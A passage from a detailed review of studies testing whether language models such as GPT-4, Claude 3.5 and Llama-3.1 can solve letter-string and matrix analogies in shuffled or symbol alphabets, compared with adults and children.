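| 2 letters moved | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| 5 letters moved | 0.76 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| 10 letters moved | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 20 letters moved | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Symbols | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 made almost no mistakes here, so it could find a character's neighbour in the list, but it solved fewer than half of the simple analogies. To solve an analogy, a model also has to work out the rule from the example and apply it to a new string, using the stated order both times. A model might manage each lookup when asked directly but fall back on the ordinary alphabet when the lookup is part of a larger problem. Lewis and Mitchell found that some answers from both GPT-3 and GPT-4 followed the ordinary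 alphabet instead of the one in the prompt.

GPT-3.5 had the most difficulty finding the preceding letter when only two letters had moved. That list is almost the same as the ordinary alphabet, so the model may have been more inclined to recall the usual order than when the list was thoroughly scrambled. Similarly, GPT-3 missed the next letter in about a fifth of the pairs with a moved letter but always found the next symbol, and symbols have no usual order to recall. But the samples are small, with 28 pairs at the lightest level of shuffling and 18 for symbols.

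The models solved fewer analogies with symbols than with shuffled letters, although the symbol problems were all of types that require a new character. If interference from the usual alphabetical order were the whole problem, the models should have solved more of the symbol analogies.

### Harder problems

Adding one generalisation cut people's accuracy by more than half, from 0.754 to 0.358. Their lead over GPT-3 shrank to almost nothing at that level, though the two averages cover different problems. About 28% of people's answers were to symbol problems, where they did much worse than on letter problems. GPT-3 was not tested on symbol problems at this level because OpenAI had withdrawn the model.

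With one or two generalisations, the models still lost more accuracy than people in the new alphabets, but the difference was smaller than on simple problems. With three generalisations, neither people nor models did much worse in shuffled alphabets than in the ordinary one. This is a floor effect. GPT-3.5 solved 7.8% of these problems overall, so a new alphabet could hardly lower its score. Lewis and Mitchell did not test symbols with two or three generalisations because accuracy was already very low with one.

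The evidence that people transfer better than these models therefore comes mainly from the simple problems. On the harder ones, people often failed to give the expected answer even in the ordinary alphabet.

### GPT-4 against GPT-3

GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3 on the simple problems, scoring 0.452 (95% interval 0.431 to 0.473) against 0.488 (0.467 to 0.509). GPT-3.5 scored much lower than both, at 0.350. In August 2023, Hodel and West also had the impression that GPT-3 did better than the then-current version of ChatGPT, though they said that this needed more tests.

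The newer models were better at reading the alphabets. Averaged over the four levels of shuffling, accuracy at naming the next letter in pairs with a moved letter rose from 0.82 for GPT-3 to 0.95 for GPT-3.5 and 1.00 for GPT-4. But GPT-3.5 had the lowest score of the three on the simple analogies.

GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3 on the hardest problems, those with three generalisations (0.195 against 0.160). Its lower accuracy with one generalisation is partly due to the symbol problems, which only the newer models were given. If GPT-4 had failed all of those, its accuracy on the rest would have been about 0.33, the same as GPT-3's.

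The scoring rule also affects the comparison, possibly by more than the difference between the two models. Lewis and Mitchell examined about 150 wrong answers to simple problems from each model and found that 22% of GPT-4's followed a consistent alternative rule, compared with 5.8% of GPT-3's. If those shares held for all the models' errors and such answers counted as correct, GPT-4 would score about 0.57 and GPT-3 about 0.52, which reverses their order. These adjusted scores are approximate because the researchers drew equal numbers of errors from each type of problem and alphabet.

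These results are weak evidence about the effect of size, because OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the models' training also differed. Lewis and Mitchell suggest that training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to hold conversations may have made them worse at these puzzles. Consistent with this, both scored slightly below GPT-3 on the original problems, which used the ordinary alphabet and did not list it in the prompt.

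The prompt may also have favoured GPT-3. It is an unfinished pattern, which suits a model that continues text, whereas a chat model is designed to answer requests and tends to reply with an explanation. GPT-4 sometimes gave answers that were too long, an error that Lewis and Mitchell do not list for GPT-3. A larger model could therefore have been better at working out the rule and still lost points on the format.

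The comparison does show that not every new OpenAI model of the period did better in unfamiliar alphabets. The published version of the paper similarly limits its claims. The preprint's title refers to large language models, but the 2025 title is *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models*. The Santa Fe Institute's announcement of the research, *Large language models still lack general reasoning skills*, kept the broader wording.

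### Digit matrices

Lewis and Mitchell also tested whether unfamiliar characters make a different kind of puzzle, the digit matrix, harder to solve. A digit matrix is a three-by-three grid with one blank cell, which the solver must fill by working out the rule. For example, if the rows are 2 5 6, 5 6 2 and 6 2 followed by a blank, the answer is 5, since every row and column contains the same three digits. Webb and colleagues modelled these problems on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used test of reasoning with shapes.

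Lewis and Mitchell changed the puzzles in two ways. In one version they replaced the digits with symbols, and in the other they kept the digits but moved the blank from the bottom right to a random cell. They tested 301 people, each on 10 problems, and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| | Original | Symbols for digits | Blank moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.715 | 0.704 | 0.771 |
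| GPT-3.5 | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.480 |
| GPT-4 | 0.810 | 0.792 | 0.477 |

Replacing digits with symbols lowered the models' scores by about 2 points, while moving the blank lowered each model's score by 33. Unfamiliar characters alone therefore do not make these models fail, but a change of layout can lower their scores greatly even when every character is familiar.

The symbol matrices were easier than symbol alphabets in one respect, because a solver only had to see which symbols were the same and which were different. The symbols had no order, so Lewis and Mitchell left out the problems in which digits go up or down by a fixed amount. Removing a repeated letter also depends only on seeing which letters are the same, and GPT-3 handled that well in a new alphabet too. Both results suggest that the difficulty lies in using an unfamiliar order rather than in the characters themselves.

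Petersen and colleagues attribute the letter-string failures to weaknesses in retrieval, abstraction and re-representation (describing something in a new way so that its structure matches something else). But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could still extract an abstract rule from a grid of symbols, at least when the rule did not involve order. A general weakness in abstraction would have lowered their scores on the grids too.

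The blank's position may have mattered so much because language models learn to predict the next item in a text. When the blank is in the last cell, the answer is that next item, but when the blank is elsewhere, the model has to produce an item that belongs earlier in the grid. Lewis and Mitchell did not test this explanation. They did ask the models to locate the blank in a simple grid, in each of the nine positions. GPT-4 was right all nine times and GPT-3.5 six times, yet both lost the same amount of accuracy on the puzzles when the blank was moved. GPT-4 had trouble making full use of the changed format even though it could read it, as it did with the alphabets.

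GPT-4 was no more robust than GPT-3.5 on any of the three measures of the gap. When the blank was moved, both models had a transfer gap of 0.333 and retention of 0.59, and their log-odds gaps were 1.54 for GPT-4 and 1.55 for GPT-3.5. Two later versions of GPT-4, from November 2023 and January 2024, were no more accurate than the June version. The models' sizes are undisclosed, which limits what this comparison shows about scale, but chat training is a less likely explanation here because both models had it and both received the same prompt.

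The models scored about 10 points above people on the original matrices and 29 points below them when the blank moved. This reversal is stronger evidence of a difference in robustness than a widening gap would be.

The order of the answers also mattered in a third kind of problem, in which GPT-4 chose which of two stories was more analogous to another. GPT-4 was right in all 18 cases when the correct story came first, but in only 13 of 18 when it came second. People scored 78% in either order.

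### A replication with Mixtral

All of these results come from one company's models. In *A Replication with Open-weights Alternatives*, De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated most of Webb and colleagues' original study with Mixtral-8x7B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They used the same digit matrices and letter strings, and a larger set of story problems to gain statistical power. For the matrices and stories, the effects were statistically significant and in the same direction as in the original study. For letter strings, Mixtral, unlike GPT-3, did not surpass the human baseline.

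The replication did not include shuffled or symbol alphabets, so it does not measure a transfer gap. It shows that even in the ordinary alphabet, not all language models share GPT-3's lead over people. Mixtral differs from GPT-3 in developer, design and training data as well as in size, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the difference.

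## Greek letters and symbols given to models of different sizes

The tests with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could not separate the effect of size from everything else that changed between those models. Stevenson and colleagues came closer by testing two families of models with published sizes, Google's Gemma-2 and Meta's Llama-3.1. Their study, published in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in April 2026, also compared the models with children, whose analogical reasoning is still developing. Melanie Mitchell is a co-author, so the study is not fully independent of her work with Lewis.

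### Five problems in three alphabets

The researchers wrote five problems in the Latin alphabet. Each has a Greek version and a symbol version that follow the same rule.

| Problem | Example | New string | Expected answer | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b → a c | g h | g i | Next letter |
| 2 | c d → c c e e | m n | m m o o | Next letter, then double both |
| 3 | e f → e h | k l | k n | Letter two places on |
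| 4 | d e → d f f | g h | g i i | Next letter, then double it |
| 5 | c d → b d | m m n n | l l n n | Previous letter, in a string of doubled letters |

All five problems require using the order of the alphabet, because every answer contains a letter that is not in the new string. Removing a repeated letter, as in the earlier tests, does not require this.

The participants were 42 children aged seven to nine, all from a Dutch Montessori school that does not use tablets or computers with that age group, and 62 adults, who took part online. Everyone began with the Latin alphabet, and the same rules came up in the same order in each alphabet. People had met each rule twice before they reached the symbols, though they had not been told whether their answers were right. This practice may have offset some of the difficulty of an unfamiliar alphabet.

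The models had a similar opportunity, because each prompt included the earlier problems and the model's own answers to them. The prompt also stated the order of the alphabet before every problem. It gave the Greek letters' names, and it included one worked example that the children did not receive. The temperature was zero, and answers were limited to 10 tokens. According to the accepted manuscript, the instructions also told the models to give only the answer.

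The main comparison uses Anthropic's Claude 3.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 405B and Gemma-2 27B, all released in 2024. Stevenson and colleagues chose them because the newest and largest model of each type did best. They tested each model 54 times, moving the letters a few places along the alphabet to create different versions of the problems.

### Accuracy by alphabet

The table gives average accuracy in each alphabet. The last three columns compare Latin letters with symbols, using the gap measures defined earlier.

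| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols | Transfer gap | Retention | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 | −0.01 | 1.01 | −0.10 |
| Children | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.67 | −0.05 | 1.08 | −0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 1.81 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 2.32 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 2.22 |

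All four models lost accuracy from Latin to Greek and again from Greek to symbols, and each drop was statistically significant. Neither group of people showed a significant change. The children's results are fairly uncertain because there were few children and their scores varied widely. Treating their Latin and symbol scores as independent gives a 95% interval from about 6 points worse on symbols to 16 points better. Even a 6-point loss would be far smaller than the models' smallest loss of 22 points.

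Averaged over the three alphabets, GPT-4o was about as accurate as the children, with a gap of no more than 7 percentage points on each of the five problems. But the average doesn't show that GPT-4o was well ahead of the children in Latin and well behind them with symbols, while the children did about equally well in each.

Claude 3.5 has the smallest gap of the four models on every measure. Its gap is smaller than GPT-4o's because it scored 17 points lower on the Latin alphabet, while their symbol scores are almost the same.

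Success with Greek letters did not predict success with symbols. Llama lost only 5 points with Greek letters, the smallest drop of any model, but lost another 47 with symbols. A model can learn the order of the Greek alphabet in training, so Llama may have done well in Greek by recalling that order instead of reading it from the prompt.

In December 2025, a University of Amsterdam press release summarised the symbol results as 67% for children and 34% for AI. The 34% is an average across four models, which scored from 14% to 48%. The press release also described them as among today's leading models, although all four were already more than a year old.

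### Each rule on its own

Stevenson and colleagues ran two simpler tests to find out why the models failed. In the first, they listed an alphabet and asked which character came one or two places before or after a given one. This extends Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension check, which covered only direct neighbours.

All four models did better with direct neighbours than with characters two places away. Beyond that, their results differed:

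- Claude 3.5 did well in all three alphabets.
- GPT-4o did well in Latin and Greek.
- Llama 405B did well in Latin and Greek but not with symbols.
- Gemma 27B was less consistent in Greek than with symbols.

The second test used analogies with a single rule each. For example, if *d* becomes *c*, then *h* should become *g*. The rules were to move one or two places forward, to move one or two places back, to repeat the last letter, and to repeat both letters. All the models could apply every rule in the Latin alphabet. Repetition, which doesn't depend on the alphabet's order, was also easy for them in Greek and with symbols. On the rules that involve order, the models varied in Greek, with Claude best and GPT-4o second. With symbols, moving one place forward sometimes worked, but all four models had trouble moving two places forward or moving back at all.

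The scores on the five main problems fit this pattern. GPT-4o averaged 0.92 on problem 1, which only requires the next character. To reach that average, it must have solved the symbol version at least about 76% of the time, even if it never failed the Latin or Greek versions. By the same reasoning, Claude solved the symbol version at least 70% of the time and Llama at least 49%. Problem 5, which requires the previous character, was the hardest for both groups of people and for all four models. The models averaged between 0.20 and 0.44 on it, and the children averaged 0.38.

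Stevenson and colleagues relate the difficulty to the models' training in predicting the next token. In a list that begins `* @ % !`, a model can find the character after `%` by continuing the list, but to find the one before it, the model has to go against the direction of the text. This is plausible for the analogies, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the models had little trouble naming the previous character when asked directly.

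A direct question contains the word "before", but in an analogy the model must work out from an example that the rule is to move back, and then apply that rule to a different string. Claude could answer direct questions about the order of the symbols, so its failures on the analogies probably come from working out the rule or applying it. Llama had trouble with symbols even in the direct questions, and may not have read their order reliably. A low score on symbol analogies could therefore have different causes in different models.

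Each model answered five questions per rule, which is too few to detect small differences in accuracy. Four right answers out of five are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 28% to 99%.

### Wrong answers

Stevenson and colleagues also sorted the answers by type. These are shares of all answers, averaged over the three alphabets:

| Type of answer | Adults | Children | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1 405B | Gemma-2 27B |
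|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Literal | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Only one rule applied | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Wrong rule | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Copied string | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Other | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Every model gave literal answers, such as *g c* for *g h* in problem 1, but people did not. Stevenson and colleagues accept that *g c* could also count as correct. If it did, GPT-4o's overall accuracy would rise from 0.65 to 0.78, well above the children's.

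The effect on the transfer gap depends on which alphabets the literal answers came from. The paper does not report this, but its totals set limits. If all of GPT-4o's literal answers were to symbol problems, counting them as correct would remove its gap between Latin and symbols. If none were, the gap could grow from 0.37 to as much as 0.52. Llama, the largest model of known size, gave fewer literal answers, and its gap would still be at least 0.28 if all of them were to symbol problems. The choice of correct answer therefore can't fully explain Llama's failure to transfer.

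Claude's most common mistake was to apply only one of the two rules in a problem, for example by moving to the next letter without doubling it. Such an answer shows some grasp of the pattern but gets no credit.

The researchers also measured how far each wrong answer was from the expected one by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. The models' wrong answers averaged just under two edits in every alphabet, and the children's were further off. Three children answered *m m* to problem 5, where the expected answer was *l l n n*. On the same problem and its variants, GPT-4o answered *l m m n* in six runs, which has the first and last letters right. All-or-nothing scoring treats these two mistakes as equal, so it would not show this kind of partial progress in a larger model.

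### Changes with model size

The study compares models of known size in two families. Gemma-2 27B has three times as many parameters as Gemma-2 9B, and the Llama-3.1 models, at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, cover a fifty-fold range. Stevenson and colleagues also plot results for Claude 3 and 3.5 and for GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o under the heading of size. Most of those models' sizes are undisclosed, so the two plots show a trend across releases that may not be a trend in size.

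Accuracy generally rose with model size, and the researchers describe the increase as especially marked with symbols. They show this only in a graph and don't print the smaller models' accuracies, so the gap measures can't be calculated within a model family from the numbers in the paper, although the full dataset is public.

The printed scores of the largest models still limit the possible improvement. Llama 405B scored 0.27 with symbols, so the gain from smaller Llama models was at most 27 percentage points. For Gemma, the gain was at most 14 points. A rise from 0.05 to 0.27, for example, would look large on a graph but could still be smaller in percentage points than the rise in Latin.

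Whether the gap narrowed depends on how well the smaller models did with the Latin alphabet. The next table lists three possible symbol scores for Llama 8B and, for each, the Latin accuracy the model must have exceeded for the gap to be narrower at 405 billion parameters.

| Assumed symbol accuracy at 8 billion | Transfer gap narrows if Latin was above | Retention improves if Latin was above | Log-odds gap narrows if Latin was above |
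|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

If the small model scored 0.05 with symbols and 0.50 in Latin, for example, greater size improved retention and narrowed the log-odds gap but widened the transfer gap. When small models start near zero, retention is the easiest of the three measures to improve and also the least informative, because a few lucky answers would change it a lot.

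Increasing model size did not close the gap between Latin-alphabet and symbol problems. At 405 billion parameters, Llama solved 52 fewer symbol problems per hundred than Latin-alphabet problems, while children solved about as many of each.

Stevenson and colleagues conclude that both larger and smaller models seem unable to form a representation of a new alphabet as they read it. Accuracy could still rise markedly with model size, because a model can solve some of the symbol problems without knowing the order well. A larger model that always solved problem 1 and nothing else would score 0.20, while a smaller model that solved none of the five would score zero. The difference would look like a strong effect of size, but the larger model would only have learned to continue a list by one place, and still could not move back or skip a character.

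Llama 405B's results are close to this case. Its symbol score of 0.27 amounts to 1.35 problems out of five, and problem 1 must account for at least 0.49 of that. The other four problems therefore contributed at most 0.86 in total, so their average accuracy was at most about 22%.

The conclusion is harder to apply to Claude 3.5, which answered direct questions about the symbol list roughly as well as questions about the Latin alphabet. It could not have done so without using the order given in the prompt. Its failures on analogies suggest that it represented this order but could not make full use of it in a longer task. The statement in the University of Amsterdam's press release that AI models lack the insight that an alphabet is an ordered sequence is harder to apply to Claude 3.5 for the same reason.

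Size was not decisive in comparisons between families either. Llama 405B, which has 15 times as many parameters as Gemma 27B, scored 19 points higher in Latin and 13 points higher with symbols. Its retention was better, but its transfer gap was wider and its log-odds gap was about the same. Its clearest advantage was in Greek, where it scored 5 points lower than in Latin, compared with 21 points lower for Gemma. The larger model therefore transferred better to Greek, whose order it could have learned in training, but had no comparable advantage with symbols, whose order it had to take from the prompt. Size may not be the reason, since the two models come from different companies.

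An earlier version of the paper covered two more families, Mistral's Mixtral models and Alibaba's Qwen-1.5. Stevenson and colleagues left them out of the main results because they did far worse than the others. The larger Qwen model has 110 billion parameters, about four times as many as Gemma 27B, so differences in training evidently mattered more than size.

### Earlier answers in the prompt

The largest models' scores also depended on details of the test. In one check, the researchers presented each problem without the earlier problems and answers in the prompt. Each accuracy figure in this check is based on roughly 25 answers across five wordings of the prompt, so the figures differ somewhat from the main results.

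| Model | Latin, with earlier items | Greek, with | Symbols, with | Latin, without earlier items | Greek, without | Symbols, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

Llama's accuracy with symbols more than doubled without the earlier items, while its accuracy in Latin fell. Its transfer gap shrank from 0.56 to 0.24, and its log-odds gap from 2.54 to 0.99. Claude's accuracy with symbols fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

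Stevenson and colleagues say that their main result still holds for Llama and Gemma without the earlier items, since accuracy remains lower in the new alphabets than in Latin. But Llama scored lower only on symbols, and its scores in Greek and Latin were the same. Claude did better in Greek than in Latin.

They also call the improvement in Llama's symbol score significant because the margins of one standard error do not overlap, which is a lenient standard. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from just below zero to about 47 points. The check shows that the gap of 0.52 in the main results is not a fixed property of the model, but it does not establish exactly how much the earlier items lowered Llama's score.

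One possible explanation is that a run of Latin and Greek problems, some with wrong answers, leads the model towards the wrong order or the wrong rule, but the study did not test this. The check covered only the best model from each company, so it is also unknown whether the earlier items affected smaller models in the same way. They would have exaggerated the benefit of size if they hurt small models more than large ones, or hidden some of it if they hurt large models more.

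### The order of the symbols

In another check, the researchers kept the symbols but reordered them by their Unicode numbers. Unicode, the international standard for encoding text, gives every character a number.

| Model | Latin | Greek | Symbols, original order | Symbols, Unicode order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
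| Gemma-2 27B | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Claude did as well with the reordered symbols as with Greek, and its transfer gap fell from 0.44 to 0.12. Gemma also improved by 32 points. Llama's small gain could easily be due to chance, and GPT-4o's score did not change.

Programming manuals and reference tables often list characters in Unicode order, so the models' training data probably included this order. The improvement for Claude and Gemma therefore suggests that much of the difficulty came from the unfamiliar order rather than the symbols themselves. A list that looks arbitrary can also be partly familiar to a model, and a test that used such a list would overestimate how well models transfer to new alphabets.

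Llama led Gemma by 16 points with the symbols in their original order, but trailed by 8 points when they were reordered. Each score comes from only about 25 answers, so the 8-point gap is weak evidence that Gemma is better on the new order. But the loss of Llama's lead makes it harder to attribute its higher symbol score in the main test to a general ability that comes with size.

The main test used only one symbol order, whereas Lewis and Mitchell used nine symbol alphabets. A second order changed Claude's accuracy by 32 points, so one order is a weak basis for estimating performance on new alphabets in general.

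There is also an inconsistency in the symbol list as the paper prints it:

`* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ { ? = :`

This list does not fit the expected answers to three of the five problems. The answer to problem 4 treats `=` as the successor of `{`, but the printed list has `?` between them. Problem 5 has the same mismatch in reverse, and problem 2 requires a `)` that is not in the list. A list without the `?` and with a `)` at the end would fit all five. Adults scored 0.89 with symbols, so they must have seen a list that matched the answers, and the most likely explanation is a misprint in the paper. If the models received the printed version, some of their correct answers would have been marked wrong. The published code could show which list was used.

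### The wording of the prompt

Stevenson and colleagues tried five wordings before choosing one. Average accuracy across the four models ranged from 0.52 to 0.74 depending on the wording, and Llama 405B's ranged from 0.35 to 0.71. They chose a plain question of the form "If A changes to B, what does C change to?", which worked best overall, though Claude did slightly better with another wording.

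One of the less successful wordings was Webb and colleagues' format, which puts each string in square brackets and leaves the last bracket open for the answer. It worked well for Latin and Greek but less well for symbols, and the researchers point out that brackets are symbols too. Lewis and Mitchell's prompt also ended with an open bracket, so it may have caused some of the drop they found between letters and symbols.

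Choosing the wording that works best for the largest models could also bias a comparison of sizes, if smaller models would have done better with a different wording. A fairer comparison would report every model's accuracy with every wording.

### Few problems and short answers

There is less evidence here than the number of runs suggests. Each model gave 270 answers per alphabet, but these came from only about 25 distinct problems: five problems and four shifted variants of each. Problems that share a rule are also closely related. If a model can't move backwards through the symbols, it will fail every variant of problem 5, and repeating the problem 54 times mostly confirms the same weakness. The runs are reliable evidence of how these models did on these problems, but weaker evidence of how they would do with other rules, longer strings or other symbol lists.

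The mix of rules matters for the same reason. Three of the five problems ask for the next character, one for the character two places on and one for the previous character. With more next-character problems, the models would have kept more of their accuracy on symbols. Any trend with model size could also change if larger models improve mainly at finding the next character.

The limit of 10 tokens kept the models close to the children's task, in which a participant just gives an answer, but it also prevented them from working through the problem in writing. To solve problem 5 with symbols, a model had to find two characters in the list, infer that the first one moves back, locate the matching character in the new string, and double the result, all before producing its first token. Children could look back at the list and count along it as often as they liked before answering.

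Stevenson and colleagues argue that models need to have learned an alphabet in training to solve these analogies reliably. They cite Webb and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 solved analogies in new alphabets by writing and running code, which they regard as very different from how children solve them. But the finding means that a model with a low score under the 10-token limit might still succeed if it could first write out the positions of the characters.

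## Code execution and step-by-step reasoning on new alphabets

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, let GPT-4 write and run code while it solved puzzles in a shuffled alphabet. Their brief report in *PNAS Nexus* replies to Hodel and West and to Lewis and Mitchell, who had taken low scores in new alphabets as a sign that GPT models depend on similarity to their training data. Webb and colleagues suggest that poor counting could explain the low scores instead. A solver has to convert letters into positions in the stated list, which takes precise counting, and language models often do this badly. A model could therefore fail the puzzle even if it reasons well by analogy.

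### GPT-4 with and without code

The researchers used Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet and all six transformations, with steps of one or two places. Ninety-nine people solved problems with one-place steps and another 97 solved problems with two-place steps, six problems each. GPT-4 worked in four different ways:

| How GPT-4 worked | Result |
|---|---|
| Gave only the answer | 21.7% correct |
| Reasoned in writing first | Better than answering directly, worse than with code |
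| Could write and run code | No detectable difference from people (p = 0.92) |
| Same system as with code, but told not to run any | 22.5% correct |

Without being told to use code or that positions mattered, GPT-4 wrote code to look up each letter's position in the list, then worked out the analogy from those positions. When it answered correctly, it usually explained the rule accurately. Of its errors, 38% followed a valid alternative rule, about the same share as Lewis and Mitchell had found in people.

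The conditions with and without code execution also differed in other ways. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) report in their preprint that the model was the January 2024 version of GPT-4. Without code, they told it to give only the answer and set the temperature to zero. With code, they let it write at length and set the temperature to 1. They scored these longer responses by hand and, when a response contained no definite answer, repeated the request until the model gave one. But the same system scored only 22.5% when it could not run code, so these differences can't explain much of the improvement.

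GPT-4 with code matched people on the experiment's puzzles, which all used the shuffled alphabet. Calculating a transfer gap would also require GPT-4's accuracy with code in the ordinary alphabet.

### Weak counting or the wrong order

Webb and colleagues found further evidence for the counting explanation when they asked GPT-4 how many places apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet. For distances of up to two places in either direction, GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time.

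GPT-4's low score on this test could come from relying on the ordinary alphabet as well as from weak counting. In Hodel and West's alphabet, 49 pairs of letters are one or two places apart, and only four of them (*x* and *y*, *o* and *p*, *m* and *o*, *c* and *e*) have the same distance and direction in the ordinary alphabet. If the test used Hodel and West's alphabet, a model that always answered from the ordinary one would score about 8%, close to GPT-4's result.

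The counting explanation also fits the one-place problems poorly, because they need hardly any counting. If *x y l k* becomes *x y l w*, the solver has to notice that *w* comes directly after *k* in the list, then find the letter directly after the last one in the new string. An earlier version of GPT-4 could name a letter's neighbour almost perfectly in Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension checks. Yet GPT-4 solved at most about 43% of the one-place problems here, if the published average of 21.7% gives one-place and two-place problems equal weight. The preprint used equal numbers of each, and GPT-4 could have reached 43% only if it failed every two-place problem.

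Counting still plays a part. In the preprint, GPT-4 without code did significantly worse with two-place steps than with one-place steps, and so did people. With code, GPT-4's difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.066).

Running code would help whether the model miscounts positions or the usual alphabetical order interferes. Code returns exact positions as plain numbers, which carry no trace of that order. The control condition is good evidence that GPT-4's difficulty lay in getting from letters to positions, but it can't show why. Repeating the experiment with symbols, which have no usual order, would help to separate the two explanations.

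### Side task or part of transfer

Webb and colleagues regard finding positions as a side task. They argue that thinking consists of separate, interacting processes, which need not develop together in a machine as they do in people. A test of analogy should therefore not depend on another skill the model is weak in, a problem psychologists also try to avoid when they test young children or animals. They also point out that GPT models have solved some other unfamiliar analogies, including the digit matrices, without code.

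One can argue, however, that finding positions is part of transferring a rule about order. A solver can't apply "replace the last letter with its successor" to a new alphabet without working out which letter follows which. When code converts the letters to positions and back, the model only has to solve a puzzle about numbers, such as 1 2 3 4 becoming 1 2 3 5, which is probably much more familiar to it than the original.

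Webb and colleagues anticipate this objection. They reply that people also solve problems by recasting them in a more familiar form, as Gestalt psychologists pointed out long ago, and that analogy itself works by mapping an unfamiliar problem onto a familiar one. GPT-4 also did the recasting itself, since it received only the unfamiliar version. This is a good reply to the claim that GPT-4 merely recalled solutions, because the model had to recognise that the puzzle depended on positions and could not have got that from a stored answer.

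The reply explains less well what the model can do without a tool. Webb and colleagues agree that people do not need code to count the items in a list, and the children in Stevenson and colleagues' study managed with only the list and time to reread it.

The disagreement is partly about what the tests were for. Lewis and Mitchell left written reasoning and reasoning models to future work because they wanted to check a published claim about models that receive a simple prompt and no training on the task. They also found this case the most interesting, and quoted an earlier remark by Webb and colleagues that the ability to solve new problems without direct training was of particular interest. GPT-4 with code execution also had no direct training on the task, since it received no examples.

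A model can skip finding letters' positions in the ordinary alphabet, but not in a new one. A large part of the transfer gap is the drop in a model's performance when it can't skip this step, so position-finding is hard to leave out of an account of how scale affects generalisation.

### Side demands and model size

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that the side tasks in a test hurt smaller models more than larger ones. Side tasks in an unfamiliar alphabet may therefore affect a comparison of model sizes as well as lower the scores overall. Webb and colleagues cite this work in support of separating counting from analogy.

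A simple model shows how this could affect the transfer gap. Let r be the probability that a language model infers and applies the rule correctly once it has the right positions, and let k be the probability that it finds the right positions in a new alphabet. Suppose that it always gets the positions right in the ordinary alphabet, and that r is the same in both. Then:

- accuracy in the ordinary alphabet = r
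- accuracy in the new alphabet = r × k
- retention = k

Retention would then depend only on how well the model finds positions. Here is an invented example:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the rule, given the positions (r) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Finds the positions (k) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy in the ordinary alphabet | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy in the new alphabet | 0.18 | 0.48 |
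| Transfer gap | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Retention | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Log-odds gap | 1.92 | 1.47 |

All three measures improve with size because the larger model is better at reading the list. Once it has the positions, each model applies the rule equally well in both alphabets, so neither would have a gap between them if a tool always gave the right positions.

A study could test this by running models of different sizes twice each, once with the list alone and once with each character's position printed beside it. If the gap narrowed with size only without the printed positions, larger models would be better at finding positions but no better at transferring the rule. Code execution is less suitable here because smaller models may also write worse code.

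Webb and colleagues' experiment also shows why the effect of computation spent while answering has to be separated from the effect of scale. GPT-4 had the same parameters and training when it scored 21.7% as when it reached human level, and the improvement came entirely from what it could do before answering. Stevenson and colleagues limited every model to 10 tokens, so their results for Llama and Gemma show the effect of size when models can write almost nothing before answering. That effect could be larger or smaller if the models could reason first.

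### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test of reasoning models on letter-string analogies in shuffled or symbol alphabets, though other tests cover parts of the same difficulty.

Counting has become much less of an obstacle. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate software, includes a letter-counting task for six models. Their combined accuracy was 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with high reasoning effort, over 3,000 answers in each setting. If weak counting was the main reason for GPT-4's failures, models like these should do far better in a new alphabet when they can reason first.

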